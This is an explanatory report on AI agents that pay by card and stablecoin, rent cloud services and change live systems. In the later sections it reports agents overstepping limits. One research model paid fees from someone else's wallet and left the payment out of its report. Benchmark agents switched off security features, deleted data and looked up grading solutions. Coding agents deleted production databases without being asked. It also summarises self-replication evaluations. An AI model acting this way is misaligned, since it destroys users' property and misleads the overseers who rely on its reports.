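Buying inside a chatbot has gone much better in China. Alipay announced in February 2026 that its AI payment service had passed 120 million transactions, according to Forrester. Most came through Qwen, Alibaba's AI app, where people mainly bought food and drinks from an Alibaba delivery service. This probably helped, because one group of companies could connect the chatbot, the shop and the payment, and a wrong lunch order costs little. It isn't clear from the figure how many of the transactions a person approved.

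### Live card payments and the demand for them

Agents have made real card payments, but few at first. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of completed transactions in pilots. In March 2026, Mastercard and Santander announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The payment ran through Santander's live payment systems in a controlled environment, and Mastercard said it was not yet a commercial rollout.

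Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that in September Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without asking the cardholder before each purchase. The cardholder can still cap spending, restrict the shops or require approval. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

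Mastercard also sees demand rising. Its head of product, Jorn Lambert, described a "turning point" in *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026). He attributed it to the sudden popularity of personal agents for ordinary consumers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. He said that a year earlier, he and others in the industry had expected agent shopping to happen through MCP and ACP, but both require some technical skill. His explanation is plausible because people who already have an agent need much less persuasion to let it shop. But Lambert sells the service whose growth he predicts, and he gave no transaction figures.

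*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026), from the same week, however, reports from Visa's earnings call that purchases between businesses looked promising but AI-driven commerce remained low overall. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because use could be growing quickly and still be tiny. Stripe, another company with a lot to gain, had already conceded in its February annual letter that some people had overhyped agentic commerce too early.

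Surveys suggest that shoppers like help from AI but want to decide for themselves whether to buy. In research commissioned by ACI Worldwide, a payments company, only 7% of US and British consumers who buy fashion said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them. Price-drop alerts were one of the two most popular features, each chosen by 35%. Many shoppers would therefore want the agent in AP2's shoe example to watch for a lower price, but few would let it buy the shoes as soon as the price fell.

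ACI's survey covered only fashion buyers, but a broader one had similar results. In March 2026, Forrester surveyed adults in the US, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI tools to answer questions. *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reports that completing a purchase was their least common use of these tools, while researching products was among the top two. Both surveys came before the autumn that Lambert calls a turning point, or at its very start, and people often change their minds about a technology once they have tried it. Forrester also found that interest in agents that buy was lukewarm but growing.

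Muse can search for products and work through a checkout, but Sataua reports that it leaves final approval of the purchase to the user. This may be part of why Muse is popular, so more shopping through it would not by itself show that people are willing to let an agent buy without their approval.

### Who bears the loss

A cardholder who disputes a purchase can ask the bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The companies involved in agent purchases have said more about the evidence in such disputes than about who pays. AP2's specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. It includes mandates and receipts in the hope that they will help the payment networks establish principles of liability, which implies that the networks have not finished doing so.

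Mastercard says that purchases through its agent products carry the same protections as other card purchases. When Sataua asked who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase by an agent, the company pointed to the records that Verifiable Intent keeps. Mastercard did not say who would ultimately be responsible if an agent went beyond its instructions.

The shop's initial responsibility is the clearest. Under UCP, the shop normally remains the merchant of record (the business that legally makes the sale) and keeps the financial liability for the sale. The shop also remains the merchant of record under ACP. With Stripe's tokens, refunds work as though the buyer had given the card to the shop directly. A buyer can therefore go to the shop first, as with any other purchase. None of the protocols specifies whether the shop can then recover its loss from the agent's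 developer.

The records would probably matter most when someone failed to make a required check. If an agent paid $140 under a $100 mandate, the signed limit would show that the wallet should have refused the payment. If the shop sent different shoes, the checkout it signed would show what it had promised. If the agent's company signed for the user and the user denied having agreed, the dispute would center on how the company obtained consent.

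The hardest case for the user is a mistaken purchase within the limits. For example, the agent might misread the request and list the wrong shoes, and the user might confirm the list without reading it carefully. Every signature would be valid, and the evidence would favour the shop. If the agent bought something outside its instructions, the user might argue that the payment was unauthorised, but the user gave the agent the means to pay. A signed record can establish these facts but can't settle how the law should treat them.

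A user can often return shoes instead of disputing the purchase, and AP2's sample shoe purchase allows 30 days for returns. In AP2's other standard example, an agent buys two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale, but many sellers don't accept ticket returns.

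## Payments between machines in stablecoins

Agents also buy from other programs. An agent may need a weather forecast, a page of market data or an answer from a more capable model, often for a few cents and from an unfamiliar seller. Cards suit such purchases poorly, so agents often pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a record of transfers kept by a network of computers, so a program with a wallet's private key can pay without a bank account.

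The most widely used protocol for these purchases is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a standard web response that had gone unused for years. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a foundation for x402 launched under the Linux Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

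### Buying a forecast for five cents

Suppose an agent requests a forecast from a paid weather service. The service's server replies with the code 402 and a short document containing the price and the address to pay. In simplified form, it might read:

```json
{
  "x402Version": 2,
  "resource": { "url": "https://api.example.com/forecast" },
  "accepts": [
    {
      "scheme": "exact",
      "network": "base",
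      "asset": "USDC",
      "amount": "50000",
      "payTo": "0xSELLER"
    }
  ]
}
```

USDC is a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle. The amount is in millionths of a dollar, so 50,000 units are five cents. The agent's wallet software then signs an authorisation for that payment:

```json
{
  "from": "0xAGENT",
  "to": "0xSELLER",
  "value": "50000",
  "validAfter": "1796428800",
  "validBefore": "1796428860",
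  "nonce": "0x7c1e..."
}
```

The signature covers every field, so raising the amount or redirecting the money would invalidate it. The two times are in seconds and set a one-minute window, close to the 65 seconds in a sample from PayAI's documentation. The nonce is a number that works only once, so the seller can't collect twice.

The client repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached, in a header called PAYMENT-SIGNATURE in x402's second version. The seller can submit the payment to the blockchain directly, but usually leaves this to a facilitator. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the facilitator verifies the payment and later submits it, without holding the buyer's money. It also pays the network fee, known as gas.

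In Coinbase's sequence, the server has the payment verified, prepares the forecast, has the payment settled and only then delivers the forecast. Settlement is the transfer of money that completes the payment. Ordinary code can handle the whole exchange, so the model's input may show only that its request succeeded.

Websites can charge for their pages in the same way. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, announced support for x402 in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. A site owner can therefore bill an agent for each request instead of blocking it. The agent needs a funded wallet but no account with the site.

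### Card fees on small purchases

A common US fee for accepting a card online is 2.9% of the sale plus 30 cents. On a five-cent forecast, that is a little over 30 cents, or six times the price. A sale has to exceed about $4.20 before the fee drops below 10% of the price. The network fee for an x402 payment is far lower, between a tenth and a quarter of a cent, based on estimates in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026).

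Sellers can also limit card fees by selling credit in advance. The fee on $20 of credit is 88 cents, or 4.4%, and the buyer can then make 400 five-cent calls. This works well for an agent that keeps returning to one seller. x402 is most useful when an agent needs one item from each of many sellers, since the agent would otherwise have to open an account and leave unused credit with every one of them.

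Most x402 payments are small, but larger ones account for most of the value. The analytics company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments were for less than 10 cents, as Grigera Naón reports. An earlier Chainalysis report, covered in Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, attributed 95% of the value to payments of at least $1. Card fees on much of that money would have been high but not prohibitive.

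### Paying without a guarantee of delivery

x402 does not tie the payment to the forecast. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A402* that this exposes both sides. The seller does the work before the payment settles, so it may go unpaid if, for example, the agent's wallet has emptied in the meantime. The buyer then pays before receiving the result, so a dishonest or broken server can keep the money and send nothing. The facilitator checks the signature and the funds but not whether the seller did any work.

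Their proposal, also called A402, builds on an older technique, the payment channel. An agent and a seller lock a deposit on the blockchain, say $100, and keep a signed record of each side's share. After a $10 purchase, both sign a new balance of $90 for the agent and $10 for the seller. They can do this thousands of times, and only the opening and closing of the channel are recorded on the blockchain. If either side tries to close the channel with an old balance, the other has a set period to submit a newer one.

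A payment channel by itself tracks only money, so whichever side acts first can still be cheated. If the agent signs the new balance first, the seller can close the channel without doing the work. If the seller works first, the agent can refuse to sign.

A402 addresses this with an adaptor signature, which is an unfinished signature that only a secret number *t* can complete. The public counterpart of *t* is *T* = *t*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly calculate *t* from *T*. The buyer's side signs the payment with an unfinished signature tied to *T*. The seller can check that this signature is genuine but needs *t* to complete it and collect the money. Anyone who has both the unfinished and the finished signature can calculate *t*. If *t* is also the key to an encrypted forecast, the seller can't take the payment without giving the buyer the means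 to read the forecast.

Because the encrypted file could still contain nonsense, A402 relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. They can produce evidence of which program they ran. A "vault" in the same kind of hardware manages the agent's channels and can combine many of them into one blockchain transaction, which also hides who bought what. The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds.

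These guarantees depend on the hardware. Li and colleagues assume that the manufacturer's evidence is trustworthy, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use. Proof that the agreed program ran also doesn't show that its forecast was good. For a single five-cent purchase, it is simpler for an agent to accept the risk and avoid the seller afterward if it cheats. A402 makes more sense for agents that call one service thousands of times, or for results expensive enough to be worth stealing.

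### A total that can only rise

By mid-2025, the blockchain Base had carried about 1,500 x402 payments. By the third quarter of 2026, Chainalysis counted over 138 million. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Grigera Naón that the trend was likely to be exponential.

But that total is cumulative, so it can't fall even if most users leave. Ling and colleagues, who studied Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, counted 64.3 million payments in November and 43.0 million in December. From January to June, payments averaged about 145,500 a day, or about 4.4 million a month, 93% below November. The number of paying wallets had dropped earlier, from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 a month to 920.

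Chainalysis also found that the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of qualifying wallets received more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes these figures as signs that developers now fund continuing work. They may be, but a company that creates hundreds of wallets to pay itself would also fund them and start spending quickly. Telling the two apart requires tracing where the money comes from and where it goes.

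### Following the money out of the cluster

Ling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to do so. In 280 days they found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million. They counted a USDC transfer only if it used the signed authorisation described above and came through one of 30 known facilitators.

The usual signs of faked trading are little help in detecting fake payments between machines. Investigators of other markets look for accounts that trade at all hours, repeat identical amounts or get their money from one source. But agents making legitimate payments also run at night, pay the same fixed price for every API call, and often have wallets that one company fills from a central account.

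Ling and colleagues instead test whether the value leaves the payer's cluster. They first group wallets into clusters if they received money from the same unusual source, often in identical amounts, or if their addresses share an improbable ending. They don't count large exchanges as a shared source, since that would put all of an exchange's customers in one cluster. They then trace money going into the wallets, x402 payments between wallets, and money leaving the wallets that receive those payments. A company may have good reason to fund a thousand agents from one account, but it has much less reason to send the seller's income back to that account.

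| Category | Test | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no value ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to one linked cluster, but some value leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payment reaches a wallet outside any cluster the researchers could link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

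Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. The payments to the operator lnpay are an example of internal payments. A single funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address. Of the $415,765 received, 98.34% went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not call these payments fictitious because the remaining $6,917 left the cluster.

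An operator can produce such numbers cheaply, since the facilitator pays the gas and the operator gets most of its capital back. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million settlements for about $355,583 in gas, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000, extrapolating from 39 receipts. A second calculation, using 612 receipts from across the period, gives $142,996, which is probably closer because gas was cheaper in the busiest months. Operators also have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings order services by completed payments and promoters of some tokens cite the same figure. The largest lasting drop in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee per settlement, although some of the big fleets were winding down in the same weeks.

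### What remains after the test

The test puts the independent economy between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper limit is what remains after excluding the fictitious payments. The lower limit is the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. The limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and the blockchain records can't show where the actual figure falls between them.

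An internal payment may correspond to a real service. For example, a company could run wallets for its customers' agents and use x402 to track services that those customers pay for elsewhere. Ling and colleagues compare this to a card processor's internal ledger, whose entries nobody would count as separate sales. The comparison justifies excluding these payments from an adoption figure, but it doesn't show that the operator faked anything, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent.

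The test can also miss connections. An operator that funded every wallet from a different exchange account might escape the clustering, and its payments would look independent. Some of the buyers behind the $187,861 could therefore be the sellers themselves, so even that figure is not a strict minimum. The lower figure also leaves out real sales to private services, because the catalogue omits them. The broader result is more secure. When the researchers gave the benefit of the doubt to every cluster that rested on only one kind of evidence, fictitious and internal payments still made up 72% of the count, compared with 85% in the main result.

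Few sellers in the catalogue appear to have found customers. Its 25,163 offers on Base pointed to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Two template sites had posted more than three-quarters of the offers. When the researchers contacted 910 of the listed hosts, just over half replied with a working request for payment.

### Finding the agents among the payers

A payment record doesn't show whether an AI model chose to buy anything, because a scheduled script can make the same request, sign the same authorisation and leave the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tries to distinguish agents' payments from scripts' payments.

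Hodge began with 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He applied two tests to the rest. The looser one accepted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

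The requirement that amounts vary is questionable. An agent that checks one fixed-price weather service every morning would fail it, and Hodge acknowledges that many current agents may be single-purpose like this. A script that buys from several services at different prices could pass. His range of a few thousand dollars a month is therefore best read as a rough estimate, though it would have to be far too low for the economy to be sizeable.

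### Why the counts differ

The three headline figures cover different blockchains and dates, and the analysts asked different questions.

| | Chainalysis | Ling and colleagues | Hodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Base | Base, with a separate count for Solana | Base, Solana and Polygon |
| Period | Mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | From May 2025; published September 2026 |
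| Payments | More than 138 million | 136.7 million on Base | 198.9 million |
| Main question | How many payments went through x402? | Did the value reach an outside party? | Does the payer look like an agent? |

The raw totals agree fairly well. Ling and colleagues found another 49.5 million payments on Solana using a looser rule, which brings their total with Base to 186.2 million. Hodge's total is larger, but it includes Polygon and covers a longer period. The two analyses also exclude similar shares of the value. Ling and colleagues classify 54% as fictitious payments, and Hodge's three filters remove about 51%.

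The two final ranges differ because Ling and colleagues count a person's script that pays a real weather service as independent business, while Hodge does not count it as an agent. Chainalysis's total is a fair measure of how many payments x402 has carried, but it doesn't show how many were independent business and gives little indication of how many an agent decided to make.

Dollar totals depend even more on what the analysts leave out. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions. Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin (2026), reported that agents settled over $73 million in the year to April 2026. The data company Bitquery used a much wider rule and found $2.59 billion on five blockchains for August 2026, but 88% of this passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Bitquery's own figure for agents'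 payments was about $57,000.

Newer rivals are even smaller. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

Settled blockchain transfers have no chargebacks, so a payer who wants a refund usually depends on the recipient to send it. An x402 authorisation limits the damage from any one purchase because it fixes the amount and recipient, but it doesn't limit how many authorisations an agent signs. An agent stuck in a loop that made 10,000 five-cent calls would spend $500. Hodge notes that such payments fall below nearly every value threshold in financial controls, and that no person reviews them before they settle.

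Agents that can make ordinary transfers from a wallet can lose much more at once. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental trading agent named Lobstar Wilde about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and the goal of turning it into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent instead sent its entire holding of a token named after it, worth about $441,000 on paper.

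Accounts differ on why the AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde mistakenly transferred its tokens. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request, while observers in Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) suspected an error with decimals or the interface. SolanaFloor links it to resets of the agent's session. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) values the transfer at $250,000, but the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000. Finder also says that the user is responsible for such errors.

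A blockchain also can't verify whether the person or program using a key has permission to do so. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was tasked with getting a trading app to run on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. It failed to obtain free test tokens, so it found someone else's wallet and used it to pay the fees. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the tokens had little real value, so this was not a financial loss like Pash's. But the model's logs include reasoning about whether it had permission, which concluded that the spending was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value.

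The model's final report omitted the payment, which OpenAI discovered only on 25 September, three months later, in an audit of earlier runs. The company has since blocked internet access in similar tests and set up immediate alerts for models that go online without permission. Blocking access or limiting a wallet's spending can prevent a payment, but an alert that arrives after settlement can't recover the money.

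## Renting servers, opening accounts and changing live systems

Programs could rent computers long before AI agents had digital wallets. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out servers, storage and databases, mostly to programmers, who may need forty servers in the afternoon and two at night. Nothing has to be delivered, because the provider's software sets aside part of a machine that is already running in a data centre. It can do this as easily for a program as for a person, so providers built APIs for creating, changing and deleting most of what they offer. Agents can now call the same APIs.

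### Infrastructure in a file

Customers with many servers seldom create them one at a time. They use infrastructure as code, which means describing the servers, networks and permissions they want in files that a program then carries out. Developers can review and test these files like any other code. With a declarative tool such as Terraform, as Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues explain in *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), the file describes the desired result and the tool works out the steps. A simplified request for two small servers might read:

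```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  count         = 2
  ami           = "ami-EXAMPLE"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
}
```

If a Terraform file requests 2 servers, changing the 2 to 50 orders another 48 when someone next applies the file. Removing the whole block that defines the servers makes Terraform delete them when the file is next applied. Terraform lists the planned changes first, so a person can stop a mistake, but a developer can also let an agent approve the list.

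Another AWS tool, the Cloud Development Kit, lets developers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages such as Python. It turns the program into a template that automated tests can check before anyone pays for a server. This suits agents well because a model that can write and debug software already has much of the skill it needs, and mistakes caught in testing cost almost nothing.

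The APIs still have gaps. *GUIOpsBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined two months of routine requests at a large cloud provider and found that staff completed 89% of them entirely by clicking through the web console. New features often reach the console before the API. But staff also liked to see warnings and charts while changing a live system, so the share of tasks that have no API is probably much smaller than 89%.

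### A booking site for a pottery studio

Suppose the owner of a pottery studio asks a coding agent for a website where customers can book classes. The agent plans what the site needs, which is somewhere to run the code, a database for the bookings and a domain name. Stripe Projects, a command-line tool from Stripe, lets it obtain these services with a few commands:

```bash
stripe projects init pottery-site
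stripe projects catalog
stripe projects add neon/postgres --name bookings-db
stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain
```

The first command sets up the project, and the second lists the services available from more than 60 providers. The third creates a database at the provider Neon. The fourth starts the purchase of a domain through Cloudflare, which can also host the site. The providers return credentials, and Stripe's tool saves them on the owner's computer, where the agent can use them.

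The agent then uploads the code with its Cloudflare credential and connects the domain. The running site also needs the database password. According to Stripe's documentation, Stripe Projects doesn't copy credentials to the live host, so the agent has to add the password with the host's own tools. Finally, the agent opens the new address, makes a test booking and looks for it in the database. If the page shows an error, the agent reads the server's log, corrects the code and deploys it again.

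Programs could do nearly all of this years ago, once a person had opened the accounts. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could now start without an account, using a protocol it designed with Stripe.

| Step | What the user did before | What happens with Stripe Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Signed up or logged in at each provider | The user signs in to Stripe, which vouches for the user to the providers |
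| Opening an account | Filled in a form | Cloudflare creates an account if the user's email address has none. Otherwise, the user approves access to the existing one |
| Entering a card | Typed in the details at each provider | The user adds a card to Stripe once, and providers receive a payment token |
| Accepting the terms | Ticked a box | Cloudflare requires a person to accept. Stripe's tool has an option that accepts providers' terms without asking |
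| Getting an API key | Copied it from a web page | The tool fetches and stores it |

The customer is still a person, the studio's owner. Stripe vouches for the owner, who holds the account and pays the bill. Stripe tells agents to stop if a browser window opens for sign-in and wait until the user has finished. It also tells them not to send users to sign up by hand for a service in the catalogue.

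Once the owner has signed in and saved a card, a whole session can run unattended. The tool has one option that accepts terms and another that accepts confirmation prompts, including the prompt before it removes a service.

To guard against huge bills, Cloudflare by default limits an agent to spending $100 a month with each provider, so an agent that signed up with all 60 providers could in principle spend $6,000 a month. Users can set lower limits for individual providers, and Stripe advises those who want to cap their total spending to set limits that add up to that cap.

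Agents can do a great deal through the APIs of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but Stripe Projects can't open accounts with those companies because they are not on Stripe's list of providers. Other ways for agents to open accounts may follow, because Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users take the same role as Stripe.

Stripe hasn't said how many accounts agents have opened this way, but it reports in its announcement of new features for the tool that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that come through its general command-line program. Most of those requests probably concern payments software rather than servers.

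### Obtaining computing power without a person

An agent without a willing customer would have to find its own money and pass identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute tests some of these skills with RepliBench, a 2025 set of evaluations covering what a model would need to copy itself to other computers. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

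The institute also reported the top score for each stage from tests of five leading models in the third quarter of 2025. The "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Stage | Top score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Obtaining a model's weights | 80% |
| Keeping access to the new computers | 70% |
| Copying the model onto them | 46% |

RepliBench's scores come from simplified tasks, including versions of buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' know-your-customer checks. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence undetected. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted. The scores combine several tasks in each stage, so they don't show how often an identity check by itself would stop a model.

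The results are also old. By late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had posted no newer scores for self-replication, though it had posted many other evaluations that year, including several of much stronger models. Current models would probably do better on the same tasks, but it is harder to guess how they would do against a real bank or cloud provider, since those companies can change their checks too.

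Agents may find it harder to earn money than to spend it. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that had their own budgets and could try to earn income. One of them, named sami, made a sale and noticed it about a day later. The amount was negligible, and the agents continued to depend on outside funding. A handful of agents in one project is weak evidence about what a determined effort could earn, but RepliBench's 84% for obtaining computing power doesn't show that a model can earn enough to cover its costs.

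### Scores on cloud work

Agents with an account and a budget can still do the work badly. Much depends on whether they can inspect and change the system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, describes 900 experiments in which agents tried to repair faults in a working 5G network core on a test site. Access to tools raised their average success rate from 10.9% to 61.1%, but larger models did not always do better.

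Several teams have tested agents on other server and cloud tasks. *DeployBench* (2026) covers getting published research software to run on a bare cloud machine. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) covers tasks in Alibaba Cloud's live web console. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers repairing and setting up servers, storage systems and databases.

| Test | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
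| Tarasova and colleagues | 100 changes to infrastructure code | 34% |
| *DeployBench* | 51 installations | 51.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Tasks in the consoles of four providers | 13.7% from screenshots, 50.1% with more help |
| *AliyunConsoleAgent* | 278 tasks in one provider's console | 65.3% |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 repairs and set-ups | 77.8% of attempts perfect |

The lowest scores are weak evidence about today's agents. The best model Tarasova and colleagues tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and it had one attempt at each change. Its code still passed 53.1% of the individual tests, so it often got part of a change right.

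Huang and colleagues' result of 13.7% came from models that had to work out where to click from a picture. On average, each model clicked the right spot less than 20% of the time. When the researchers also supplied the page's underlying structure and divided the work among several agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 2.4% to 48.9%. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, but inaccurate clicking clearly explains many of the failures, and agents that use an API don't have this problem because they don't need to click on anything.

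The Alibaba test is more realistic because it ran on the live service and checked each result against the provider's own log of actions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 65.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 62.1%. These figures are probably too low, because the largest group of failures came from gaps in the test set-up, such as a task that required a backup when the system made backups only once a day. The researchers also trained a much smaller model for this console, raising its score from 43.3% to 63.5%. It cost 0.56 yuan per task, against 15.50 for GPT-5.5, so a company that wants to automate its own console may not need a leading model.

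### Stopping when the service works

In *DeployBench*, 102 of the 181 failures occurred because the agent chose to stop before the software worked properly. Gao and colleagues found similar behavior in stronger agents. They gave 18 combinations of model and agent software three attempts at each task. Every agent had full administrator rights, usually 30 minutes, and no help. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, had the highest average score, 89.2%, and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. Neither it nor the second-best agent got a perfect result in any attempt at two of the tasks.

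The agents were good at getting a service running again. Across all 18 combinations, they passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it shouldn't be applied to cloud work in general.

One of those tasks came from a real incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new identity no longer matched the central registry, which blocked users from their data. The best attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks. They restored the data but left the incident marked as open, which a person might fix quickly if they noticed. A repair that disappears at the next restart is more serious, because the fault can return long after the agent has reported success.

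Some agents also took destructive shortcuts. Gao and colleagues used a language model to review the logs and kept warnings on 27 of 16,511 commands. Three were destructive file operations, including the deletion of a live copy of a database. Two switched off a security feature across a group of seven machines to get around one faulty setting. The other 22 were attempts to look into the grading system, and one agent fetched the published solution, so a few scores are too high. The logs were incomplete, so the count can't be used as a rate of dangerous behaviour.

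A more ordinary and more common mistake was opening a damaged database before saving the separate file that held its latest changes. An agent did this at some point in 13 of the 18 combinations. Opening the database can erase that file, and with it the data the agent was supposed to recover. The agents made this mistake, which experienced administrators learn to avoid, while trying to find out what was wrong.

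Companies that use such agents report better results. One operator cut the time to diagnose faults by 77.3% over six months, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*. But every such report comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently reproduced the results.

### Two deleted databases

Gao and colleagues rebuilt their machines after every attempt, so a deletion only lowered the agent's score. PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses, had no such protection when a coding agent deleted its live database in April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

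Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company Railway, describes an agent that decided, while working on an unrelated task, that a deletion would help. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway token on the developer's computer and sent a single request to delete the storage volume that held the database.

This was possible because the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane says he created it only to change domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could do more. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company hadn't made the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

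The mistake was worse because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, whereas a person who deleted one through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway already knew of this difference. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

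PocketOS recovered all its data. Crane and early press reports said the backups had been deleted too, but Abdelwahab writes that they had only appeared unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that customers could now undo deletions through the API for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. According to Railway's documentation, AI agents can no longer run its command for deleting individual files. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a similar statement.

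The 48-hour window is a good remedy for this particular mistake if someone notices in time. It offers less protection against an agent that logs in to the database and empties the tables, because that agent doesn't send Railway a request to delete a volume. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, arguing that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But the agent at PocketOS had a command line and a token, so it could have bypassed those tools.

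*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a second case, from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it. The model reported its mistake, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames the unlimited rights the developer had given the agent. If the agent's login had worked only on the test copy, the same mistake would have produced an error message. Stripe Projects lets developers keep test and live credentials in separate files for this purpose, though an agent that can read both files can still pick the wrong one.

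## Sending messages, making calls, filing forms and hiring people

The deleted databases mostly hurt the companies whose agents deleted them, but an email, phone call or official form goes to someone who may not have agreed to deal with an agent. Its effect depends on what that person does next. Mistakes here are also harder to reverse, because restoring a backup doesn't help once someone has read a message. Gmail's "undo send" button works only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending.

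### Emails, texts and public posts

An agent sends a text message in much the same way as an email. Companies such as Twilio connect software to the telephone network and rent out numbers. The agent's tool passes Twilio's API three things, shown here in simplified form:

```json
{
  "From": "+12155550100",
  "To": "+12155550123",
  "Body": "Your table for four is booked for 7 pm."
}
```

When an agent sends a text through Twilio, the first response usually shows only that the message is in a queue. Confirmation that it reached the phone comes later, if at all, so the agent has no basis for immediately reporting that the text has arrived.

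US phone companies require businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register and describe the messages they plan to send. This makes it harder for an agent to start texting thousands of strangers. Email has no comparable registration requirement, and spam filters are the main barrier to unsolicited bulk email.

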